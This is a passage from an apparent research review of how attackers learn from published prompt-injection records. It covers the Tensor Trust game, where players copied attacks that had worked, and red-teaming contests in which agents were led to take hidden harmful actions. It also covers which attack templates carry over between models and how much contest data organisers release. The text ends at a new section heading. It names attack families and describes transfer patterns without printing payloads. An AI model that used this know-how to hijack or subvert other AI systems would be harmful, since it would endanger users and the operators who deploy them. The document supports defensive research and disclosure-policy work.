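If these results carry over, public records should help adversaries refine known attack families faster. Readers can start from the best published version, as members of the open group did in the programming contest, and need fewer attempts to improve it. This depends on readers being able to see how well each attempt worked. Contest entrants saw an exact score for every program, while readers of an attack log may see only that the model refused.

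Open records should also lead people to find fewer new attack families than they would working separately. This prediction is less certain, because Boudreau and Lakhani couldn't separate the effects of narrower search from those of lower effort, and Mason and Watts found that faster sharing helped. Contest archives offer a partial check, since they show how quickly new attacks appear as attempts accumulate.

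Public records of failed attacks should help attackers most where a working approach already exists. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest disclosing work early when the best approach to a problem is well known and wide experimentation is less useful. By the same reasoning, a record of near-misses and attacks that no longer work should help attackers more than a long list of refusals from a system that nobody has broken.

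Unlike the contestants, real attackers choose whether to publish. The contest software automatically showed every submission to the open group, but attackers can keep their best jailbreaks private and still read what others publish. More than 40 people in the open group looked at other entrants' code and never submitted any.

### When the target changes

In all of these experiments, the target stayed the same while people searched, but a developer who repairs an AI system changes which attacks work. *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) discusses models of social learning which predict that people will copy less in an unstable environment, because what others know may be out of date.

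Repairs could also change whether fast or slow sharing works better, because slow-sharing groups took time to pull ahead. In the medicine game, the fully connected groups led early on, and in Brackbill and Centola's contests, the average model in the fast-sharing groups was 69% better just after the first round. If a developer repairs the system so often that attackers must keep starting again, they may never reach the stage at which variety helps. Old records would then be less useful, and it would matter more to share new ones quickly.

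Repairs can also reverse the narrowing that open sharing causes. The fully connected groups in the medicine game stayed on one path because it kept producing results. If a developer blocks a popular family of attacks, the people who relied on it have to look elsewhere. But when attackers have converged on a few families, the developer has fewer things to fix, and each repair stops more attackers than it would if they had searched separately. That advantage depends on blocking the whole family, because open sharing is most effective at speeding up work such as producing variants.

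## A game in which targets could read every attack

Experiments with gene-sequencing code and imaginary medicines can only suggest how attackers would use a record of other people's attacks. Tensor Trust, the game in which players guard virtual bank accounts with written instructions, gives more direct evidence. Its logs record which attacks each player received and which ones that player later sent.

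### How the game worked

A defence in Tensor Trust consists of an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The attacker writes a text without seeing any of them. The game inserts that text between the two instructions and sends the result to a language model. If the model replies "access granted" and nothing else, the attacker takes 10% of the account's balance, or 5% if the defence has no closing instruction. If the attack fails, the defender earns a small reward. Defenders can't have the model refuse everyone, because the game accepts a defence only if the model grants access when given the right code.

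Toyer and colleagues distinguish hijacking, which gets the model to grant access without the code, from extraction, which gets it to reveal enough of the defence for the attacker to work out the code and enter it. Defenders could choose among three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo faced 78% of the attacks on other players.

Within the game, players could read other people's attacks only in their attack history, which showed what others had sent to their own account. A public feed of recent thefts listed only account names and amounts. Each player thus saw much less than a public forum shows, though the most popular texts reached hundreds of accounts.

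Toyer and colleagues expected successful strategies to spread until most active accounts could resist them. The first nine weeks brought such waves. Most players began by asking the model directly for access, then moved to a particular role-play, and later to an obscure string of characters that GPT-3.5 handled erratically. But these waves don't show how the strategies spread. A player might have learned one from the attack history, worked it out alone or heard about it on the Discord chat server that Toyer and colleagues invited players to join for tips.

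### Attacks that arrived and attacks that went elsewhere

To isolate the role of received attacks, Chen and colleagues analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those attacks succeeded. The rest were players' tests against their own defences or in a practice area.

Chen and colleagues compared texts rather than players, because busy players both receive and make more attacks, which would skew a comparison between players. Each time a player first received a particular text, the researchers picked about five others that had gone to similar accounts (those with the same model and a balance in the same band) in the previous 24 hours, but not to this player. They excluded texts the player had already used or would receive in the next two weeks. They then checked which of the received and comparison texts the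 player sent to somebody else within a week.

The analysis excluded texts shorter than 40 characters and those containing the account's own access code. This left 245,829 cases involving 3,910 players.

| What happened to the player who received the text | Cases | Reused within a week |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| It failed but leaked the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
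| It was a near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| It failed in any other way | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Matched text that never reached the player | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

Players were roughly 300 times as likely to send a text that had just beaten them as a comparable text that had been sent to someone else. The first day accounted for 81% of the reuse of successful texts over two weeks. Almost two-thirds of all copies matched the original character for character, and the rest differed only in capital letters or spacing.

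Readers of the history copied only 0.72% of failed attacks, but there were so many failures that this came to about 1,550 copies, compared with about 1,380 copies of successful attacks. Failures made up more than 40% of the copying. Some of these texts had probably worked on other accounts, so copying them may not have been as odd as it looks.

### What the adjustments rule out

A well-made text is more likely to succeed and may also be more attractive to copy, so part of the gap in copying between successful and failed attacks could come from the texts themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore compared players who had received the same text with different results. They also held constant the player's defence and the attacker who had sent the text, and adjusted for the text's popularity and the player's experience of attacking. An attack that had beaten a player was still 7.3 percentage points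 more likely to be copied than one that had failed, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 8.5 points.

Players copied successful attacks more often than matched texts that had gone to other people, and this result held under every method. The difference was 8.8 to 10.0 points, depending on the adjustments. The result for failed attacks depended on the method. In the raw figures, players copied them more often than matched texts, but when Chen and colleagues adjusted for both the text and its popularity, the estimate fell to 0.7 points below the matched texts. That estimate is hard to take literally, because players used the same texts only 0.034% of the time when the texts had gone to other people. The statistical model assumes that influences add up, which may work badly for something so rare.

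Attackers and targets may also have known each other, so a target could have learned an attack in a chat rather than from the history. If so, the target should also have picked up other texts by the same attacker, including those sent only to third parties. Targets used those other texts no more often than matched texts from strangers. A general friendship or shared community is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a friend could still have passed on the one attack in question.

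Some of the effect depends on rivalry. Leaving out pairs of players who had each attacked the other at least five times reduces the advantage for successes from 8.8 points to 5.4. Leaving out copies made within ten minutes, which might come from one person with two accounts, reduces it only to 7.5.

### What players took from near-misses

Tensor Trust counts near-misses as failures, but a casual reader could take them for successes because the model's replies open with "access granted". A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 104 such replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did.

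With the defence and the sender held constant, players copied near-misses no more often than ordinary failures. The estimated copying rate was half a point lower for near-misses, with an interval from 1.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The history also showed whether each attack had counted and how much money it took, and players seem to have relied on that information.

Leaked access codes fit the same pattern. The game scored a leak as a failure too, but in 68% of cases the attacker entered the code within an hour and took the money. Players copied 9.5% of the leaks that led to such a theft and 3.0% of those that did not. Psychologists' accounts of copying whoever does best would predict this difference.

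The results change when variants count as well as exact copies. Chen and colleagues grouped texts into families by how many short runs of characters they shared. They then measured how often players who received a text from a family they had never used went on to attack with a different text from that family. After an ordinary failure, the rate was about 2.1%. A near-miss raised it by 2.2 percentage points, roughly doubling it, and a success raised it by 2.6 points.

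Chen and colleagues suggest that a near-miss points readers towards a family of attacks, even though its own text isn't worth copying. If so, near-misses are the part of a failure record that helps cumulative discovery, as in the hypothetical search where one near-miss revealed the right family of candidates.

Some of the 2.2 points, however, may come from targets simply copying successful attacks. In 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within the next hour, almost always with another text. The target could then read both attacks, and copied the later, successful one in 18% of cases and the near-miss in 1.4%. If the two texts belonged to the same family, copying the second would count as using a relative of the first.

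A stricter measure counts only variants that nobody had used before the player received the original. Reading successful attacks raised the chance of sending such a variant by 2.5 points. For near-misses the estimate was 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.7, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. The evidence that reading attacks led to new variants is therefore good for successes but weak for near-misses.

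Persistent attackers may have succeeded just as often after an ordinary failure as after a near-miss, so the 58% figure does not prove that near-misses lie close to successes. Only comparing the two success rates would settle the question.

### Repair after a break-in

Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches to see whether players used the history to make repairs, as its designers intended. They counted a breach only the first time a family of attacks hijacked a particular account.

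In 73% of these cases, the owner didn't return within a week, so nobody was there to repair or copy anything. The owners who returned were busy.

| Owners who returned within a week | Within an hour | Within a day | Within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a changed defence in place | 32% | 62% | 78% |
| Tested the family of attacks on their own defence | 20% | 37% | 42% |
| Used the family against another player | 15% | 37% | 45% |

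The 45% figure is much higher than the 10% reuse rate for successful attacks because it includes variants and leaves out absent owners. It may also include some players who were already using that family. Frequently breached players raise the figure too, and it falls to 39% when every player counts equally.

Some repairs after a breach were not responses to it, because active players revise their defences often. Players were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defences within a day of a breach than within a day of a failed attack on the same account. In nine out of ten changes they rewrote the instructions, and in most of the others they switched to a different model.

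The changed defences did work better. After a breach, further attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. But this comparison alone doesn't show that the repair caused the drop, because an attack might become less effective against every target as it grows familiar.

For each breach, Chen and colleagues therefore measured how the family's success rate changed against the target after the repair, then subtracted the change against all other defenders over the same period. If success fell by 30 points against the target and by five against the others, for example, they would attribute 25 points to the repair. The average was 24.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 36.

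This estimate needs attacks from the same family on both the target and other players, before and after the repair. Of the 2,688 breaches that led to a changed defence within a week, only 203 qualified. They involved 123 players and 62 families, and five of those families carried 45% of the weight in the estimate. Leaving out any one of the five still leaves the estimate between 22 and 30 points, so it doesn't depend on any single family. The qualifying breaches are unusual, however. They involve very popular attacks, and the owners typically took 17 hours to change their defence instead of three. Attackers also chose whether to come back, and those who did may not be typical.

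In the logs, when the owner left a newly breached defence unchanged, later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time. This gives some reason to doubt the possible objection that such a defence can only improve.

Repairs blocked exact copies much better than variants. When Chen and colleagues counted only the exact text that had caused the breach, its success rate fell by 47 percentage points more against the target than against other defenders. When they defined a family of attacks more loosely than usual, the difference was 16.5 points. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the exact text got through 86% of the time before a change and still got through 36% of the time afterwards. Owners could have caught many of these failures by running the old attack against the new defence, but fewer than half of those who returned ran any such test within a week.

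A player's repair also protected only that player. A third of the people who copied an attack used it on the person who had sent it to them, sometimes along with other targets. The rest used it only on third parties, whose defences hadn't changed. Businesses that each write their own instructions for a model are in a similar position.

### Who copied attacks

Whether an attack succeeded affected which text its target later sent, but not how likely the target was to attack. Players attacked someone in the week after receiving an attack about 40% of the time, whether the attack they received had succeeded or failed. Those who did attack were 31 percentage points more likely to copy the attack they had received if it had succeeded.

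Copying was concentrated among players who were already attacking heavily. Compared with a failure, a success raised the chance of reuse by only 0.4 percentage points for players who had made no attacks in the previous week, but by 17.4 points for those who had made 50 or more. Total experience mattered little after accounting for recent activity.

Of the 3,244 players who ever attacked anyone, only six copied their first attack from one they had received. But only 77 had received any attack by then, so the rest had none to copy. At least 1,171 accounts received attacks without ever sending one, though many of these may have had no active owner. There is no sign in the logs that reading attacks led players to start attacking, but the game offered few chances for that to happen.

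This suggests that the concerning readers of public records are those already trying to break AI systems, because they can use a working attack as soon as they see it.

### Where successful attacks came from

Chen and colleagues also sorted 300,092 attacks by what had happened before the attacker first used the text, to see where the attacker could have found it.

| Before first using the text, the attacker | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
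|---|---|---|---|
| Had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Had received a related text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Had no known source, and nobody had used it yet | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Had not received it, but others had used it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Texts that players had received earlier were four times as likely to succeed as texts that nobody had tried. The typical attacker reused a received text only occasionally and mostly wrote new ones, most of which failed. Players wrote so many new texts, however, that these still accounted for almost half of all successes.

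The last row covers players who used texts that were already in circulation but that nobody had sent to them. They might have found the texts on Discord or elsewhere online, or seen them through a second account. They succeeded nearly as often as players who had received the text in an attack. The benefit seems to come from having a text that already works, wherever it came from, and the game's history was one of several sources.

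When a player had received a text before using it, the sender had often received it from someone else. The longest such chain ran through seven players.

All these shares describe the order of events, not their causes. Someone who received a text in July and used it in August may have got it from a friend in between. The 48.1% also overstates how much players discovered alone. The families group texts by similar wording, so a player who read an attack, understood the idea and put it in new words counts as the first user of a new text. Chen and colleagues had the research assistant compare 30 pairs of texts that narrowly missed being placed in the same family, and 73% of the pairs relied on the same technique.

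### Whether the history sped up discovery

The logs show that players quickly copied the attacks that had worked against them. No version of the game hid the attack history, so the logs can't show whether it led players as a group to find new attacks sooner. Without the history, players might have found the same attacks later, shared more of them on Discord, or explored more widely because they had fewer successes to copy.

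Players seem to have built on earlier discoveries. Toyer and colleagues describe players who picked out strategies from attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and combined them into stronger ones. Some ideas came from public posts outside the game. The obscure string that spread through the game had first appeared in a LessWrong post listing words that GPT-3.5 couldn't repeat. Another popular method came from Twitter, where someone had shown how to make the model ramble, and Toyer and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it for prompt injection. Turning a public record of odd behaviour into an attack is a stronger example of building on others' work than copying a text, but the evidence here is two anecdotes.

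No one assigned attacks to players at random, either. The matched texts partly make up for this. The game also recorded only that an attack had reached an account, not whether its owner opened the entry, so the owner's recent activity serves as a rough substitute. When players had been active in the hour before an attack arrived, they were 37 percentage points more likely to reuse it if it had succeeded than if it had failed. At other times, the difference was less than five points. This is consistent with reading the entry having an effect, but players who are online are also more likely to be already attacking.

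Toyer and colleagues have published the game's source code, so another team could learn more by running an experiment in which some players see the full text of attacks and the rest see a summary or nothing. This would measure reuse and repair well. Discovery across a whole community would be harder to measure, because players who can't see the history would still receive attacks inspired by it. Measuring it would require several separate games, some with a history and some without.

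The numbers are a limited guide to behavior outside the game, because the money was virtual and the rules rewarded players for attacking one another. A business that finds a prompt injection in its logs has little reason to use it on a competitor, so its staff would presumably copy far fewer than one in ten attacks. Criminals who read the same logs might copy more.

The models also date from 2023. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's newer GPT-5-Mini on attacks from the game. It resisted 86% of them when the defence was in the system message, which the model should obey above all others, and 76% when the defence was in the developer message, one level below. Training it to follow that order raised these figures to 94% and 91%. In 2023, GPT-3.5 resisted only 18% of the hijacking attacks in a test set from the game, though Toyer and colleagues had chosen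 attacks for that set partly because they beat GPT-3.5.

Stronger models make successful attacks rarer, which could make reading other people's attacks either less or more useful. There would be fewer working attacks to copy, but each would save its reader more failed attempts.

### Four ideas for showing attacks to their targets

Chen and colleagues use these results to propose four hypotheses about how to design systems that show owners the attacks on their own accounts or applications. There is no experimental evidence for any of them yet.

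The main proposal is to separate the information an owner needs for a repair from the text that others could reuse. A security tool could describe the technique and identify the instruction it defeated without showing the attack. Alternatively, it could release the full text only after the owner has changed the defence, much as an embargo delays the details of a software flaw. A delay looks worthwhile because most reuse of successful attacks in Tensor Trust happened within a day. But when owners both changed their defence and used the attack on someone else, they usually changed the defence first, so releasing the text only after a repair would often have made little difference.

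Because players mostly chose attacks that had worked, Chen and colleagues also suggest that tools be most careful with attacks that have just succeeded. But those are the attacks that owners most urgently need to understand, and withholding the text might slow their repairs. A summary would do more to stop people who copy attacks than people who adapt them, because a reader who can write their own version may still learn the technique from it.

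Their third idea is to let owners test a received attack against a revised defence without being able to copy the attack's text. This would preserve one of the most useful things players did with the history. The tool would have to hide any reply in which the model quoted the attack.

A platform could watch for accounts that make many attacks and start sending texts that have recently succeeded against others. In the game, copying was concentrated among accounts that made many attacks, so this could be a good warning sign. However, the operator must be able to see both the original attack and the copy, as the game's operators could. When someone copies a jailbreak from a public forum and uses it on another company's model, the records of the original and the copy are in different places.

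## Prize contests and the release of their transcripts

In a prize contest, organisers put AI systems online, set harmful goals and pay people who get the systems to carry them out. Tensor Trust players could read the attacks on their own accounts, but entrants in the largest prize contests could not read each other's attacks. A contest's value as evidence about collective learning depends on how much entrants can see of each other's work.

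### What entrants see while a contest runs

The security company Gray Swan ran a large contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants chose a scenario and one of 22 models with hidden names, then wrote an attack and read the reply. An automated judge immediately decided whether the attack had worked, and entrants could appeal to human experts. The rules, in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, required entrants to write every attack by hand and keep it private until 30 days after the contest ended. Leaderboards ranked entrants without revealing their methods.

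Entrants could still talk to each other. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article on the company's site, Croft invites readers to join nearly 7,000 people "sharing tactics" on Gray Swan's Discord server. The ban covered the attacks themselves, so general tips may have spread during the contest. The ban ended on 6 May, and two days later one successful entrant posted a thread on X explaining several attacks. Croft's article reprints parts of the thread and another winner's methods.

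Gray Swan used the same platform for its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Entrants again saw the replies to their own attacks and did not know which model they were attacking. They probably worked under a similar ban on sharing.

In Microsoft's contest, LLMail-Inject, entrants wrote emails meant to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message that its user had not asked for. Entrants never saw the assistant's output (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). After each attempt, though, the website showed them how far the attack had got by reporting whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the email had escaped detection, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether the address and content were right.

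Microsoft's *Announcing the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) announced $10,000 for the top four teams and a live scoreboard. The website also listed how many teams had solved each level, so a stuck team could see whether anyone else had solved it. Teams couldn't read their rivals' emails, but they knew which defences they faced, because the organisers pointed them to published descriptions.

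### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The targets in the Arena were AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios, each with its own harmful behaviour for attackers to bring about. Eighteen involved tools such as email or shopping services, 15 writing code, and eight operating a computer through its screen.

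In each scenario, the entrant controlled one piece of outside data that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. A successful attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide this from the user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attack had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

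Entrants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers would seldom know this much. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any separate filters, so the results apply to the models alone. Filters do not stop every attack, though. Dziemian and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 paper on testing its classifiers as evidence that human testers still get past proposed defences.

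The contest lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants elicited all 37 behaviours in the main rounds from Gemini, but only 13 from Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues also plotted the running total of successes against the number of attempts on each model. The lines were roughly straight, which means that late attempts were about as likely to succeed as early ones. The success rate against Opus, for example, stayed at about one in 200 attempts. A model's line would have curved upwards if entrants had quickly become better at attacking it, and would have flattened if they had been using up a small supply of weaknesses.

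### Why a steady success rate is hard to interpret

A contest's success rate can stay flat while entrants improve, if they run out of easy targets and move on to harder ones. Suppose entrants become twice as likely to beat any given target, but move from targets that a beginner beats on 4% of attempts to targets that a beginner beats on 2%. Their success rate is still 4%.

Arena entrants could switch models and scenarios whenever they liked, and new scenarios arrived partway through. The prize rules of the 2025 challenge encouraged switching, because an entrant earned nothing extra for making the same model do the same thing twice. Anyone who succeeded had a reason to try something they had not yet managed, which would usually be harder. A steady success rate under these rules would suggest that entrants were improving.

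The lines also show attempts rather than time. If entrants worked faster as they gained experience, successes per day could have risen sharply while successes per attempt stayed the same.

Another difficulty is that the overall line mostly describes a few dozen people, because the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged almost 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. The top 50 also produced about 88% of successes. If these are the same 50 people, they succeeded at about the same rate as occasional entrants. That would mean either that practice helped them very little or that they chose harder targets.

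A count of successes also doesn't show how much they differ. The organisers removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, but a text with one word changed still counted as new. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may contain the same attack repeated. The Arena had between 15 and 20 successes for every combination of model and scenario, so many of them came after somebody had already succeeded against the same model in the same scenario.

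Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models rose more steeply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that entrants may have found an effective strategy and then used it repeatedly. For two further models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, they link sharp rises to entrants discovering attack templates that worked in many places.

The evidence suggests that these bursts came from individuals rather than from a discovery spreading through a community. Dziemian and colleagues identified five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. Four of them each came from a single person reusing their own discovery. Nine people used the fifth, perhaps because they all knew the same technique before the contest.

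The Arena is good evidence that attackers who mostly can't read each other's work keep succeeding at a steady rate. But no group of entrants could read everyone's work, so the Arena can't show whether sharing would have raised that rate.

### Attacks that work on other models

The most widely successful template presented the task to the agent as a simulation. It appeared in 63 closely related attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a record containing such a template became public, readers could adapt it to many targets by changing a sentence or a few words. However, the five templates together account for only 117 attacks, so most successful attacks used less general methods.

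To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues ran each of 2,679 sampled successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

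Some of this transfer may come from how entrants worked. Entrants who beat one model could adapt the attack for another before submitting it, so the sample contains attacks already shaped to work on several models. Attacks are also unreliable. An attack often failed even when Dziemian and colleagues reran it on the model it had originally beaten.

The 2025 challenge showed the same pattern. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, found that attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and that models from the same company shared weaknesses. One short template worked for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

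A public archive's usefulness to an attacker therefore depends more on which models its attacks have beaten than on how many attacks it contains. A few dozen attacks on the strongest model could be more useful than thousands on a weak one.

### Signs of learning in other contests

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase (2024–25) | 621 | 370,724 | About 3,000 (0.8%) |
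| Agent Red Teaming (2025) | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) |

The success rates aren't a ranking of defences, because the contests had different goals and rules. In LLMail-Inject, for example, most attacks also had to get past a detector.

Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many attempts each successful team made on a level before first beating it. The average was 89 against a classifier applied to the text of an email, 159 against a detector based on the model's internal activity, and 506 against a second language model used to judge each email. The number varied greatly between teams.

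Teams may have needed fewer attempts as they gained practice. Against the text classifier, they needed an average of 157 attempts on the first level and only about 50 on each of the other three. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that teams often found a strategy that worked on one level and then used it on others. But the first level was also unusually hard on one of the two models, GPT-4o-mini. Against the language-model judge, teams needed more than 500 attempts on the third and fourth levels but only 225 on the second, so practice can't explain all the differences between levels.

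For a second phase in spring 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked attacks from the first phase, along with close paraphrases. This forced the 218 new participants, and anyone who returned, to find different wording. No attack on GPT-4o-mini got past all the defences combined. Because the organisers changed so many things at once, they can't say how much the blocklist contributed.

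The attackers adapted to at least some defences. The original text classifier caught 60% of first-phase attacks that had made the assistant try to send a message, but only 43% of such attacks from the second phase. The original internal-activity detector caught 76% from the first phase and 90% from the second. Attackers seem to have become better at writing emails that looked harmless, but this didn't help them against a detector based on internal activity rather than text.

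Contestants could learn without reading each other's attacks. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), a member of the third-placed team says they learned a lot from the published papers on the defences and from analysing attack results.

OpenAI's o3 model joined the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge late, after entrants had had time to practise on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on o3. GPT-5.1 joined the later Arena halfway through, but the GPT models still ranked among the harder targets there.

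Croft interviewed an entrant who broke 924 combinations of model and behaviour, out of at most 968. The entrant tied for first place but ranked fourth on speed, so at least four people reached that score. If they obeyed the ban on sharing, the best attackers broke almost everything without reading each other's work. Reading it could have made them faster but could have added little to their totals, while less skilled entrants had far more to gain.

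The same entrant had a method that worked on every model except one, and spent several hours rewording it for that model without success. The entrant then started again with a different idea and succeeded in ten minutes. Groups in the medicine-mixing experiment also got stuck on an approach that had worked well, and this account suggests that a person working alone can too.

Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which every attempt failed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret, and about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against obeying emails. At the 0.5% success rate that entrants achieved against Opus 4.5 in the Arena, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. However, the tasks were different, and each person made only three attempts on average. Teams in LLMail-Inject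 typically needed far more, so most people in Irarrázaval's challenge had little chance to learn from their failures.

### How much organisers release

Early contests tended to publish everything. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, entrants tried to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase, and the organisers released more than 600,000 attacks. Later organisers have disagreed about whether to do the same.

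| Contest | Released to everyone | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt (2023) | The full dataset | – |
| LLMail-Inject (2024–25) | All 461,640 submissions, the contest software and most of the defences | One commercial classifier |
| Agent Red Teaming (2025) | A paper with some shortened examples | The attack dataset, including 4,700 attacks chosen for a private benchmark |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | The test environment and 95 attacks | Almost all the attacks, shared in part with AI companies and in full with government institutes |

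Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the released data to improve their methods. They argue that the risk is limited because the attacks had a narrow goal in a simulated email program, and that defenders need realistic attacks to test against. Entrants agreed to publication when they signed up.

The released transcripts also let other people study how attackers learn. Each record has a time stamp, a team number and the stage the attack reached, so a researcher can follow a team from its first failure to its first success. The 2025 Agent Red Teaming dataset is several times larger, but outsiders can't use it this way.

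Gray Swan gave different groups different amounts of the Arena data. Anyone can download the test environment and try their own attacks in it. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all of the data.

The 95 public attacks all worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and did not transfer to any closed model. The sample contained 276 attacks on Qwen, so the organisers withheld about two-thirds, presumably because most of the withheld attacks had worked on a closed model. This is a sensible way to choose attacks, since it gives researchers real examples that are of little direct use against the most widely used systems.

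The attacks may still be harmful. The researchers ran each attack only once on each model. An attack that works one time in ten on each of the ten closed models they tested would have a 35% chance of failing on all ten and appearing not to transfer. Readers could also improve the attacks, and old copies of Qwen may remain in use.

Sharing each company's data only with that company has a different drawback. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best, working on the other companies' models at least 44% of the time. Anthropic and the government institutes received these attacks, but the other companies did not. The makers of the weaker models therefore lack some of the records they need most, unless Anthropic or one of the institutes warns them.

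Another contest, b³, took almost the opposite approach to choosing what to publish. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, its organisers collected 194,331 attacks and released only a subset they described as lower quality. Releasing weaker attacks carries less risk, but a defence that stops them may fail against stronger ones.

### Who has used the records since

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether their archive could help produce new attacks. They gave GPT-5.4 successful attacks from the second phase in batches of ten and had it build up a list of techniques, which contained 12 families by the end. GPT-5.4 then used the list to write 500 new attacks, without feedback on its attempts. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2, although both models are newer than the contest.

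This is close to cumulative discovery, but the researchers report no comparison with 500 attacks written by GPT-5.4 without the list. The model may have learned most of these techniques in training, in which case the archive added little. Such a comparison would require few resources and would directly measure how much an attacker with an AI system gains from a public archive.

Some of the old attacks also worked, without rewriting, on models that had not been in the contest. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the archive, 58% worked on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. In a simulated coding assistant, 37% worked on GPT-4o. After a language model rewrote the attacks for a new goal, deleting calendar entries, 45% worked.

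Private records have produced new attacks too. Gray Swan sells an automated attack service called Shade, which it trained partly on techniques from its contests. The AI company Reflection hired Gray Swan to test its open-weight model, Beam, before release. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), Shade made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Outside biology and chemistry, few individual attempts worked, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios. The test doesn't show how much the contest data contributed, because Shade also learned from other sources.

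Government institutes have so far described plans more than results. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI says it expects to use the Arena data to improve its security tests and to advise on future contests.

All of these users are researchers or defenders, who have reason to publish their work. Criminals don't disclose which datasets they use, so the lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that contest archives are safe to publish.

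### The missing experiment

None of these contests randomly assigned entrants to work with or without access to other people's attempts. Organisers could do this by copying the design of Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, with open and closed groups matched by skill and attacking the same targets.

The organisers could add more groups to learn which part of a record matters. Some groups could see only successful attacks, others only failures, and others a short description of each technique without the text of the attack. The organisers would compare how soon each group first broke a target, how many families of attack it found, and how well its attacks worked on a model that nobody had seen during the contest.

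The experiment would need many entrants. Teams in LLMail-Inject needed 506 attempts on average to beat the language-model judge, with a standard deviation of 948. If open records halved that average and the spread stayed the same, researchers would need about 220 successful teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The contest's first phase had 292 teams in total. Comparing medians might require fewer teams, but organisers would still need several separate groups in each condition, because members of an open group influence each other.

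Sorting entrants by skill matters because a few people account for most of the activity. If organisers split the Arena's participants into eight groups at random, each group would have about six of the 50 most active people, and one extra expert could decide the result.

Opening the records for a random half of the scenarios would be simpler than splitting the entrants into groups, but it would probably understate the effect of sharing. Entrants would apply what they read to the closed scenarios too, and the same attack can work in many scenarios, as the Arena's most successful template did in 21.

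Leaks between groups would cause a similar problem. Entrants who know each other from Discord could pass attacks to friends in closed groups. Organisers could check for leaks by looking for long, identical texts in groups that had no permitted way to share them.

If only the top entrants win money, people in an open group may hold back their best attacks until the last day so that nobody can copy them. The organisers could pay part of each prize to the people whose earlier attempts the winner used, as Boudreau and Lakhani did, but they would have to offer the same total prize money in the closed groups.

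The risk could be small, because a new contest could use older models and the same goal as LLMail-Inject, which asked entrants to make an assistant send a harmless message. Gray Swan has the platform and the entrants. It held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for its new Arena. Organisers could also strengthen every group's defences halfway through, to see whether the open groups recovered faster because they had more attacks to build on, or more slowly because they had all relied on the same ones.

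## Communities that share jailbreaks

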